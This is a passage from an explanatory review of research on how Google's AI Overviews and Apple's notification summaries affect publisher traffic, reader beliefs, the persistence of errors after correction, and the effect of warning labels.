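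Chapekis and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a regression, a statistical model that they used to estimate the link between overviews and clicks. They held constant the number of words in the search, whether it began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. The model also included a separate baseline for each person, so that people who rarely click anything would not distort the result.

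For short searches that weren't questions, the odds of clicking a result were about half as high when an overview was present, and the odds of ending the session were about 61% higher. (The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) For questions, the model's coefficients imply that the odds of ending the session were only 18% to 31% higher. Part of the raw gap between 26% and 16% therefore seems to come from the kinds of search that get overviews.

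The model can't distinguish a question with a one-word answer from a question of the same length that needs a whole article, so Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the trade site PPC Land. The study used real searches by its panel, so the charge of skew is hard to assess unless Google says what a typical mix of searches looks like.

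### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided the problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* by deciding at random who would see overviews. They recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension on a desktop computer. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people took part for two weeks each. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

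More than 95% of the people in the first two groups either noticed no change to their searches or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the experimenters.

The extension also recorded when Google tried to show an overview to someone whose overviews were hidden. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search in both groups. According to PPC Land's account of the revised paper, people made 0.62 organic clicks per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 when it didn't. The share of zero-click searches was 54% with the overview hidden and 73% with it shown. The effect of showing an overview is then:

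fall in organic clicks = (0.62 − 0.37) ÷ 0.62 = about 40%

rise in zero-click searches = (73 − 54) ÷ 54 = about 35%

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports exact figures of 39.8% and 34.5%, based on unrounded data. The April 2026 draft gave 38% and 33%, which some articles still quote.

Both percentages are relative to searches without an overview. Relative to searches with one, hiding the overview raises clicks by about two-thirds, which is the same gap. The direction is easy to get wrong. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* correctly reports a 39.8% fall, but a few lines later describes clicks as "increasing" when Google shows overviews.

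The paper's definitions also differ slightly from everyday usage. An organic click is any click from the results page to an outside website, including through a link in the overview but excluding advertisements. A zero-click search is one with no organic click, so a search still counts as zero-click if the person only clicked an advertisement or switched to Google's image results.

Out of 100 searches with an overview, 73 led to no outside website, but 54 would have ended that way without the overview. The overview accounts for the other 19, so attributing all 73 to it would overstate its effect almost fourfold.

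The same caution applies to statistics about Google as a whole. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside site. In the experiment, the share across all searches, including those that never triggered an overview, was 60% for people who saw overviews and 50% for people who didn't.

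### How far can we trust the experiment?

Two checks support the result. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked at similar rates, as expected, with 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search. After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups. Clicks fell among people who began to see overviews and rose among those who stopped seeing them. Only about 60% of participants still had the extension by then, so the swap is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

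Dropouts can bias an experiment if one group loses more people than another, or loses a different kind of person. In this experiment, 713 of the 770 people in the two main groups stayed active for the full two weeks, and both groups lost people at a similar rate. The AI Mode group lost many more, and some of its members installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen treat its results as exploratory. Those who remained in that group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 among people using ordinary Google.

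The sample is less representative than Pew's. PPC Land reports that 3,710 people began the screening survey and the researchers rejected 1,574 as ineligible and another 581 because of their browsing history. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The researchers also excluded 19 people who turned out to work as search-quality raters for Google.

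The larger gap is that nobody took part on a phone. An overview fills more of a small screen, and Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may show no cited sources until the user taps "Show more". This suggests that people on phones open sources even less often, but neither study tested it.

The paper is a working draft that has not completed peer review, but Agarwal and Sen publicly registered their plans the day before recruitment began. The registry entry, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, lists clicks on the results page among the main outcomes, so they can't have picked that measure after seeing the data. They had planned for about 1,500 participants and ended up with roughly 30% fewer. The shortfall matters little for the large effect on clicks, but more for the smaller effects they looked for and didn't find.

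### Which clicks disappear?

Almost the whole effect on clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In the April draft, showing a top-placed overview cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. For overviews placed lower down, people made 0.69 clicks per search with the overview hidden and 0.68 with it shown.

The experiment doesn't show whether Google could restore publishers' traffic by moving overviews down the page, because Google chose the position of each overview. It may put them lower on searches where people already know which site they want. The high click rates on those searches fit that explanation.

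The top-ranked result lost the most clicks. With an overview at the top of the page, it received 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. When people wanted information, showing an overview reduced clicks by 0.26 per search, according to PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people were trying to reach a particular site or buy something, although they had far fewer of those searches to study.

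In a laboratory study, *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) showed people AI-written answers above the traditional list of links. Participants still looked mostly at the top left of the page, which search researchers call the "golden triangle" and where the AI overview now appears.

Allawati and colleagues also found that people still looked at the ordinary links in much the same pattern as in older studies, though they engaged significantly more with the AI-written text. Click counts don't record these looks. Stephen Punwasi, for example, noticed the error about Hulk Hogan's death from a headline, without opening the article. The share of people who click nothing is therefore larger than the share who see only the overview. The size of the gap is hard to estimate because people in a laboratory know their eyes are being tracked and may look around more than they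 would at home.

### Were the lost clicks worth having?

Google doesn't accept that overviews harm the web. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has called the remaining clicks "higher-quality clicks" and said that overviews reduce "bounce clicks", meaning visits that end almost at once. Her colleague Nick Fox questioned the methods of studies that found falling traffic and said that "from our point of view the web is thriving". Search Engine Journal notes that Google has released no data to support the claim about bounce clicks.

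It is plausible that overviews remove mainly low-value visits. Someone who opens a page, reads one number and leaves gives the publisher very little, and an overview could supply that number instead. But if so, hiding overviews should have brought those visits back and lowered the average quality of visits in the group with overviews hidden.

Agarwal and Sen checked this in three ways for the revised paper and found no significant difference on any of them between people who saw overviews and people who didn't. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any further activity. Time spent on the sites was also about the same.

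This is good evidence against the strong version of Google's claim, that the lost clicks were nearly worthless, but weaker evidence against a milder version. The extra clicks made up only about 40% of all clicks in the group without overviews, so any difference in their quality would be diluted in the average. Suppose 28% of the extra visits (an invented figure) ended within ten seconds, compared with 18% of the others. The group's average would rise only to 22%, and an experiment of this size might miss that four-point difference.

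Google may also be measuring something else. In Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said that he and Agarwal couldn't see whether people went on to buy anything, and that Google might be looking at particular kinds of user or at much larger samples. He said he would take into account any data Google provided, but had not seen any.

After the two weeks, both groups rated their overall satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. There was no measurable difference between them, so the survey doesn't show the large gain in satisfaction that might make publishers' losses easier to defend. Agarwal conceded on the podcast that people may not remember a slight gain in convenience two weeks later. The survey could detect bigger changes, since satisfaction in the AI Mode group was 1.14 points lower. Neither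 the survey nor Google's measure of satisfaction with Discover could detect errors that people didn't notice.

The finding that overviews don't change how often people search is uncertain. In the April draft, people whose overviews were hidden made about five fewer searches over the two weeks than the other group's average of 98, with a margin of error from about 22 fewer to 12 more. If overviews lead people to search somewhat more, publishers would recover a little of the traffic they lose on each search.

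### What Wikipedia lost

The total traffic a website loses depends on how many of its visitors come from searches that show an AI overview. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated the loss for Wikipedia, which publishes its traffic data and is among the sites that AI summaries cite most.

Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared the number of visits that search engines sent to English Wikipedia articles before and after that date, and did the same for the German and French versions of those articles. They then took the difference between the changes:

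effect of overviews = change in English traffic − change in German (or French) traffic

This removes the effect of anything that affects all the languages equally, such as the Olympic Games, which send people to articles about athletes in every language. Anything that affected only English readers would still distort the result. If English readers took up chatbots faster than German readers did, the method would count some of the visits lost to chatbots as lost to overviews.

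Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Any traffic Wikipedia gained from the links in overviews evidently didn't make up for this.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, put the loss at about 15%. It used all page views instead of search visits, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. In the revised version, a comparison with Japanese alone still gives a fall of 16.5%, although over a shorter period. The estimate evidently depends a great deal on which languages English is compared with.

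Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also calculated how far English could have drifted from the other languages for unrelated reasons before they could no longer rule out a zero effect. The margin wasn't wide, at around 40% of the largest pre-launch change for German and 35% for French.

Wikipedia's estimated 5% loss can be consistent with the 40% in the experiment because the two percentages have different bases. The 40% applies only to searches that trigger an overview. The Wikipedia estimate covers all search visits to the English edition, including those from countries that didn't have overviews yet. If 13% of Wikipedia's search visits would have come from searches with an overview, and 40% of those visits disappeared, the total loss would be 0.13 × 0.40, or about 5%.

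### A thousand people and one false overview

If 1,000 people saw the same false overview and then behaved as Pew's panel did, about 10 would open a cited source. Another 80 would click an ordinary result, 260 would leave the browser, and the remaining 650 would search again or go to another site.

This assumes that the error doesn't prompt people to check. That is reasonable for a mistake like the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum, which nobody would find suspicious. It is much less reasonable for a report that a famous person has died, which many people would try to confirm.

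The number 10 is also uncertain. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews produced about 8% of all clicks in their data. If that share also holds for searches with an overview, those links get 0.08 × 0.37, or about 3 clicks per 100 searches. Up to 30 of the 1,000 people would then open a cited source, and at least 970 would not.

Some of those 970 won't believe the error because they already know the right answer, find it in another result, or never read the overview. Readers who open a source don't always discover the mistake, either. A reader who checked Google's claim about competitive eating among tech journalists would have found Thomas Germain's hoax, which supported it.

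The experiment instead measured how often the overview itself kept people from going further. It did so in 19 of every 100 searches, or about 190 of the 1,000.

The false overview also affects the roughly 540 people who would have clicked nothing with or without it. Without the overview, they would have read the titles and extracts of the ordinary results, some of which were probably correct. An estimate of harm based only on lost clicks would leave these people out.

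### Do people open the alerts behind a notification summary?

The search studies can't show how many people stop at a notification summary. People who type a question into Google want an answer and have time to look for it, while people who get a notification may be in the middle of a conversation. Publishers also write alerts to be useful to people who never tap on them, so few taps would be normal even without Apple's summaries.

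Checking a notification summary takes less effort than checking an overview. One tap reveals the original alerts, which would probably have exposed the error about Luigi Mangione. To check an overview, a reader has to open a web page and find the right passage.

A person can read a summary on a locked screen and dismiss it without tapping the alerts underneath. The publisher can count how many people open a story from an alert, but not how many stop at the summary.

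Researchers can use surveys to estimate how many people receive news alerts and how often they open them, but surveys are less suited to finding out how many people stop at a summary. Someone who read a line on their phone at breakfast may well not remember by evening whether the BBC or Apple wrote it. To answer the question directly, researchers would need to know how many people expand a summarised stack, how many then open a story, and how many would have opened it from the original alert. Neither Pew's panel nor the Chrome experiment provides any of these numbers.

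Notification summaries could do harm even if they had no effect on how often people open stories. Suppose that 50 people in every 1,000 open a story from its alert, whether or not Apple has summarised it, so the publisher loses no readers. Without the summary, the other 950 would see only a sentence written by an editor. If the summary is false, those who don't expand it see a false sentence instead.

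## Do brief summaries change what readers believe?

Experiments mostly find that brief summaries shift readers' beliefs modestly toward whatever the summary emphasizes, even when the rest of the page gives the other side. Researchers show the summary to some people, withhold it from others and compare their answers. They need this comparison because people doubt some of what they read, forget most of it and already have opinions on many subjects.

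### One results page, two summaries

The most direct test comes from Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. This is a different team from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, who audited AI Overviews. In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults an imitation search results page on one of four disputed topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods.

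For each topic, every page listed the same 12 mock results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word "AI Overview" of either the benefits or the harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the 12 results and was instructed to highlight one side in each. The benefit summary for raw milk mentioned easier digestion, protection against childhood asthma, a stronger immune system and nutrients that pasteurisation reduces. It left out *E. coli*, kidney failure and bird flu, which all appeared elsewhere on the page. People shown the harm summary read about the dangers in the summary itself.

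All participants could read the same claims about a topic, including some false ones that the researchers corrected afterwards. The summaries only repeated part of the page, so any difference between the groups must come from what the summaries stressed.

After looking at the page, participants rated the product or practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise), and the researchers averaged the three ratings. They also asked how likely people were to use the product and what they thought of a related policy. The table shows how much each summary changed the average rating, compared with no summary.

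| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (*d* = 0.25) | −0.40 (*d* = −0.27) |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (*d* = 0.09), not significant | −0.35 (*d* = −0.21) |
| Policy view | +0.06 (*d* = 0.04), not significant | −0.34 (*d* = −0.23) |

"Not significant" means that chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The effect size, *d*, puts each shift in proportion to how much people differ anyway:

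*d* = difference between the groups' averages ÷ spread of individual scores

Attitude scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a shift of 0.38 is a small effect (*d* of about 0.25). If we picked one person who had seen the benefit summary and one who had seen no summary, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. The average would also shift by 0.38 if 38 people in every 100 moved up by one point and everyone else stayed the same.

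The effect looks larger when we compare the two summaries with each other. The average attitude was 3.81 after a benefit summary, 3.05 after a harm summary, and 3.43 for people who saw neither. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the average reader ended up mildly in favour or mildly against, depending on whether the summary repeated the benefits or the harms described on the page.

### Intentions, policy and position on the page

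Xu, Dash and colleagues conclude that the summaries influenced attitudes, intentions and policy views, because the two types of summary, tested together, had a significant effect on each. Tested separately, only the harm summaries had a significant effect on intentions and policy views. The researchers disclose that they chose the combined test after registering their plan. This choice makes little difference for attitudes, where each type of summary had a clear effect by itself, but it makes the results for intentions and policy views look more uniform than they are.

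The researchers compared the two types of summary directly and found no significant difference in their effects on any of the three outcomes, so the table doesn't establish that only warnings persuade people. They had designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.20 or more, so it could easily have missed a real effect of 0.09 on intentions.

The policy result for raw milk is also puzzling. Participants rated their support for the statement "The sale of unpasteurized or raw milk should be restricted." A list of dangers ought to raise support for restrictions, yet the harm summaries lowered the score. The researchers probably reversed the scale, so that a low score means strong support. This would also explain the very low average of 2.18 among people who saw no summary. But the paper doesn't mention a reversal, and without one, the harm summaries would have reduced support for restrictions.

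The summary's position on the page affected only readers' attitudes. The average attitude score after a harm summary was 2.92 with the summary at the top and 3.17 with it in the middle. For benefit summaries, the averages were 3.89 at the top and 3.74 in the middle, a gap that chance could explain. Even in the middle of the page, the summaries moved attitudes in the expected direction, so putting overviews lower down would probably weaken their influence without removing it.

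### Familiarity and trust

Benefit summaries influenced attitudes more among people who were less familiar with the topic. For each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale, the effect shrank by about 0.19 points. A two-point increase in familiarity would therefore reduce the effect by as much as the average effect of a benefit summary. Familiarity did not clearly change the effect of harm summaries on attitudes.

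Xu, Dash and colleagues suggest that arguments are more persuasive when they are new to the reader. This is plausible, and it matters for search because people often look up topics they know little about. But novelty doesn't explain why harm summaries were about as persuasive to people who already knew the topic.

Trust in AI also strengthened the effect of benefit summaries, by 0.25 points for each point of trust. These summaries had a clear effect on attitudes only among people whose trust score was above about 3.4 out of 6. With harm summaries, trust made no clear difference to attitudes, but people who trusted AI more shifted further on intentions and policy.

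These patterns are less certain than the main result. The researchers could randomly assign people to see a summary, but they couldn't randomly assign trust in AI, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade. They also asked about familiarity and trust after participants had seen the page, which may have changed the answers. For example, someone who had just read a confidently worded summary about fluoride might feel more familiar with the topic.

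### How far does the experiment apply to real searches?

The summaries in the experiment were deliberately one-sided. As far as anyone knows, Google doesn't instruct its model to describe only the benefits of raw milk, and a real overview would probably mention the risks. Ordinary AI summaries often frame the news, as Pastorino and Moosavi found, but this is usually a milder fault than leaving out one side entirely. A typical overview therefore probably has an effect smaller than 0.25.

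Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than it would be in ordinary life. Participants spent an average of about a minute and a half on the page, where they could also read the opposing arguments. Someone who reads only an overview never sees those arguments. People may also meet the same emphasis in many searches, whereas participants saw one summary once.

Nobody could click on the results, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would have checked the summary or whether checking would have changed their minds. The researchers say they used clickable results in a later study, which was under review when they wrote the paper and does not seem to have been published yet.

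Participants also answered right after seeing the page, so the 0.4-point shift might last for months or disappear within hours. Some people may have answered in line with the summary because it was fresh in their minds, without changing any opinion they would act on.

The design also can't show whether it matters that an AI wrote the summary, because no group saw a one-sided paragraph by a person or a balanced paragraph by an AI. Repetition could explain part of the effect, since readers saw one side's claims twice, and that would happen whoever wrote the summary. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, people first rated how interesting some headlines were, and later judged those headlines to be more accurate than new ones.

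About a fifth of participants were wrong about whether their page had included an AI summary. Leaving them out did not change the pattern of results, so the influence evidently didn't depend on confusion about what was on the page.

### Slant that nobody asked for

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use because some of its summaries had no deliberate slant. The researchers asked 1,912 Americans to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read a default, liberal or conservative version by GPT-4o. All the versions were factually accurate.

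Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

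The default summaries moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. For the default summaries, the researchers had told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. In further tests, GPT-4o also tended to give similar events a liberal framing, even without that instruction.

The result for the default summaries is fragile, though. When the researchers looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers, they found no significant effect in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each one. The evidence for an effect is stronger for the liberal summaries, which influenced all three groups about equally. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservative readers.

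Wikipedia is also only a point of comparison and may be slanted itself. The experiment shows that switching from one accurate summary to another can move opinions slightly, but not which of the two is closer to neutral. GPT-4o is no longer a recent model, and others may lean differently. Daniel Karell, the senior author, called the effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, but said they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That worry is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test repeated use.

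A summary can also affect what people say they would do. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summary framed the product more positively. This doesn't mean that AI summaries generally help sell products, since models in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tended to play down the positive sentiment in product reviews. A decision to buy a product based on one review is also much easier to influence than a settled view about vaccines or strikes.

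### How many people accept a wrong answer?

Framing experiments measure a shift in the average, but with a factual error the simpler question is whether the reader believed it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) comes closest to counting how often that happens. Its researchers recorded people's beliefs before and after they read an AI response, in one task that involved checking facts and another that involved evaluating opinions. People switched to the AI's opposing side in 21.0% of cases and did not change their belief at all in 22.1%.

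In the remaining 57% or so, people's beliefs changed in other ways, such as becoming stronger or weaker. More answers were near the ends of the scale after the fact-checking task, so the AI had left many people more certain. Switching sides is a good outcome when the AI is right, so the 21% figure doesn't measure how many people fall for errors.

Other researchers have planted errors deliberately, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several of their experiments. In one, people choosing a car used an AI search tool that sometimes gave false product information. In another, people looking for medical information received wrong answers in which the AI expressed different kinds of uncertainty. In a third, researchers gave people wrong answers to factual questions, with or without explanations and sources, and recorded whether they asked follow-up questions to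 check the answers.

Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) summarise this sort of research in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*. AI tools make searching faster, but accuracy can fall significantly on hard questions when the AI gives false facts, and users often don't verify fluent answers. People in these experiments could have checked the answers, so giving readers the means to check is evidently not enough.

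However, using a tool for an assigned task differs from seeing an overview that appears unrequested. Someone choosing a car in an experiment loses nothing by choosing badly, but might check the information if they were spending their own money. Published studies have not yet measured what matters most here, which is what share of people who see a false overview on a working results page believe it, and what share open a source.

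### What a headline does to the article beneath it

Psychologists studied misleading headlines long before AI summaries existed. The best-known experiments, reported in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014), tested headlines that stressed a minor point of the article instead of its main one. Participants also read the article, so they had all the information they needed to correct a false impression.

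In the first experiment, 51 Australian students read two factual articles and two opinion pieces. One factual article reported a small recent rise in burglaries within a larger long-term fall. Half the students saw the headline "Downward trend in burglary rate" and half saw "Number of burglaries going up". Both headlines were true, but the second emphasised the small recent rise over the larger long-term fall.

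Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports that students who saw misleading headlines answered 46% of the questions about the factual articles correctly, compared with 58% for students who saw suitable ones. But according to StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), their conclusions remained sound. The mismatch between headline and article was obvious enough for them to notice and allow for.

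For the opinion pieces, the result was the reverse, and the headlines affected what readers inferred but not what they remembered. Big Think describes a piece about fluoride in which a member of a citizens' association disagreed with major health organisations that cited 50 years of research. The headline was either "Fears of Fluoride in Drinking Water" or "Fluoride Beneficial in Drinking Water". A reader could remember what both sides had said and still come away more worried because of the first headline.

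This result matches the later experiment on search summaries unusually well. Both studies included fluoride and genetically modified food as topics. People in both had access to both sides of the argument, but a few prominent words on one side still influenced them.

In the second experiment, 47 students read made-up crime reports, each with a photograph of somebody involved. The headline was sometimes about a different person from the one pictured. When the headline was about the criminal and the photograph showed a victim, students formed a worse impression of the victim's face. Apple's summary about Rafael Nadal contained a similar mismatch, but its readers had no photograph or caption to correct it.

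Ecker and colleagues give two reasons why the article doesn't fully undo the headline's effect. The headline shapes how readers interpret the article, and they then have trouble updating their memory when the text contradicts their first impression. Both reasons are plausible, but the samples were small (51 and 47 students from one university), so the exact scores deserve little weight. Headlines also matter less on some subjects. The Engaging News Project points to research in which headlines such as "gene causes high blood pressure" had little effect on attitudes to genetics.

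These experiments only partly apply to people who read just the summary, because the students had to reconcile a headline with an article. Someone who sees only "Council votes to close library" on a locked phone misses the detail about June that the article would have given them. False impressions should therefore be more common among people who stop at the summary than among those who read on. They may also be weaker and fade sooner, since a glance at a phone is less memorable than an article read carefully for an experiment.

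### Why a correction doesn't undo the error

Psychologists have repeatedly found that false information keeps affecting people's reasoning after a correction, a pattern they call the continued influence effect. An incorrect summary may therefore still influence readers who later learn it was wrong.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual way to test whether a corrected claim still affects what people believe. People read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event. An early statement suggests a cause, and a later one corrects it. In a well-known version about a warehouse fire, early reports imply that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later report withdraws this. The researchers then ask questions such as why the fire spread so quickly, and the answers show which cause people have in mind.

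Many people still rely on a stated cause after it has been withdrawn, even when they remember the correction or researchers have warned them that false information tends to persist. One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in the story. Readers told that carelessness didn't cause a fire still have no other explanation until they are given one.

Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012), in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, illustrate the effect's practical consequences with the 1998 study that suggested a link between a common childhood vaccine and autism. The study caused considerable fear in Britain even though the Department of Health and other organisations immediately pointed out the lack of evidence.

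How plainly the false claim is stated also matters. In *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, people relied more on false information when a text stated it outright than when it only implied it, with or without an intervention to counter it. On that evidence, "Netanyahu arrested" should harm a reader more than the misleading hint in "vaccine lawyer", although newspapers are unlikely to print a correction of the hint.

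*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports that corrections lasted longest when they showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because people later recognised them as corrections. A new alert about Luigi Mangione's next court appearance would therefore be a poor correction of "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". It would imply that he is alive and well, but readers may not connect it to the earlier claim because it doesn't mention it.

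A good correction of a notification summary must quote the false line and reach the people who saw it. The BBC doesn't know who they are, and Apple didn't send them a correction. Google's overviews are also hard to correct, because the text may have changed by the next search. The laboratory research probably understates how long such errors last, since everyone in those experiments received the correction.

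### Readers are often sceptical

*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), finds that people judging news headlines are more likely to doubt a true one than to believe a false one. This tendency toward scepticism appears with headlines alone and is stronger when they come with a picture.

This gives reason to doubt that people believe whatever their phones display. It also suggests a different harm, since if false summaries lead people to distrust alerts, they may stop believing accurate ones.

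But the participants in those studies knew they were supposed to judge the news, which probably made them more careful. In the experiment on repeated headlines, people who first rated the headlines for interest later found them more believable than new ones, but people who first rated them for truth did not. Someone who glances at a locked phone to see whether anything interesting has happened is more like the people who rated for interest. *Illusory implications* also concludes that incidental exposure to false statements can lead people to believe them.

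### Is a summary better than nothing?

For many stories, reading an AI summary should be compared with reading nothing, though most criticism compares it with reading the article. People ignore most of the alerts on their phones, so those who read in a one-line summary that a court has issued a warrant learn something they would otherwise have missed. Someone who would never have searched through ten web pages about fluoride may learn something from 100 words.

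People can learn well from short texts. Xu, Dash and colleagues cite research from 1980 in which people remembered more from summaries than from full texts. In two experiments reported in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read AI-written historical summaries scored significantly higher on knowledge tests than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. The gains appeared across income, sex and ethnic groups, and they didn't depend on whether readers knew that an AI had written the text.

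Politically biased summaries improved people's scores too. Together with the same researchers' results on opinions, this suggests that readers can learn facts from a summary while their political views shift slightly. A publisher or search company that measured only learning would count such a summary as a success.

Other research is less encouraging. Researchers from Wharton and New Mexico State University ran seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about subjects such as gardening, health and scams, using either chatbots or ordinary web search. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports that chatbot users learned faster but ended up with shallower knowledge. The advice they wrote on the subject included fewer concrete facts, and raters found it less informative and less trustworthy. Hedrih's *Learning from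 AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026) reports that chatbot users also felt less invested in the advice they wrote.

Both sets of results can be right. Karell and colleagues gave everyone a text and tested which facts they remembered, which favors a clear summary. The other researchers compared reading a ready-made answer with finding and combining several sources, which takes longer but makes people think. If both are right, a summary is a good substitute for one article that someone would have read passively, but not for their own research.

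Everyone in these experiments read something, so none of them compares reading a summary with reading nothing, the comparison that defenders of summaries care about most. Reading something accurate almost certainly teaches people more than reading nothing. The experiments also used summaries of whole subjects or events, presumably much longer than a line on a lock screen, so the gains may not apply to notifications.

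Readers' own impressions are weak evidence either way. Schott and colleagues added AI summaries to a search engine for social scientists and tested it with 30 people. Participants tended to report less effort and more confidence in their decisions, but the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also checked ten sample summaries from the same model and found only five fully correct, so any added confidence may have been misplaced. The much larger Chrome experiment by Agarwal and Sen found no clear gain in satisfaction either.

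Whether an imperfect summary is better than nothing also depends on what a mistake costs. For someone who knows nothing about a subject, would have read nothing else and believes the summary, it is worth having if:

accuracy × benefit of a true belief > (1 − accuracy) × harm of a false belief

Oumi found that 91% of AI Overviews' answers were correct. At that rate, if 100 readers each believed one answer, 91 would learn something true and nine would come to believe something false. The summaries would do more good than harm unless a false belief did more than about ten times as much harm as a true belief did good (0.91 ÷ 0.09 is about 10).

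A false belief about the year Bob Marley's home became a museum does almost no harm, so the summary is worthwhile. But one false belief about the safe dose of a drug could easily outweigh ten true ones. News about a named person is more like the drug example, because much of the harm falls on someone other than the reader. Ten people who correctly learn that a man has appeared in court gain very little, while he may lose a great deal if one person wrongly believes he has been convicted.

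## Do warning labels help, and who answers for errors?

Apple and Google both warn people that AI summaries can be wrong. A warning might lead readers to check a summary, or only to believe it less. In experiments, AI labels have either lowered trust in both true and false text or changed very little. A court in Munich has ruled that a label doesn't free Google from liability for a false overview.

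### Can a warning work at a glance?

Apple shows a red warning when someone turns on news summaries, then a small line under each summary identifying Apple Intelligence as its author. Google labels its answers "AI Overview" but doesn't show further explanation by default. In the German version, according to the Munich court's judgment (LG München I, 2026), users have to click three dots to open a box with information about the source.

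Apple's set-up warning is the easiest to take in, because people see it on a settings screen when they aren't busy with the news, but they then have to remember it months later. The permanent line appears at the right moment, but people spend only a second or two on both it and the news, and those who see it many times a day probably stop noticing it. An explanation behind three dots mostly reaches people already suspicious enough to look for one.

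Readers also can't tell from a general warning which item is false. The false line about Luigi Mangione appeared in a summary with two accurate items. A label would have applied equally to all three, so readers who took it seriously would have had to check or doubt them all.

Doubting every summary does harm when most are right. Oumi found that 9% of AI Overviews answers were wrong. At that rate, if a warning cut the share of answers readers believe from 80% to 70%, for true and false ones alike, then for every 1,000 answers they would avoid nine false beliefs and lose 91 true ones. The warning would be worthwhile only if false beliefs did so much harm that not showing the summaries would be even better.

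A reader who opens the original alerts avoids this trade-off, because they can accept the true items and reject the false one. A label is therefore much more useful if it makes people check the alerts than if it only makes them wary.

### What experiments with labels find

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people judged information to be less accurate when it carried an AI label. The label's effect did not differ significantly between one-sided and balanced texts, so it evidently wasn't much of a defence against framing.

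Making the use of AI more prominent reduced the loss of perceived accuracy, although one would expect a more prominent warning to increase it. Perhaps readers who see a label with no further detail imagine that no person was involved.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, cites earlier research by Altay and Gilardi, who found that AI labels lowered trust in headlines even when the headlines were true. It also describes a study in which Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs. All ten convinced participants that AI had made or edited the content, although people trusted some designs more than others. Labels therefore seem to help readers identify who wrote something, which was part of the BBC's complaint against Apple, but to do little to help them judge whether it is right.

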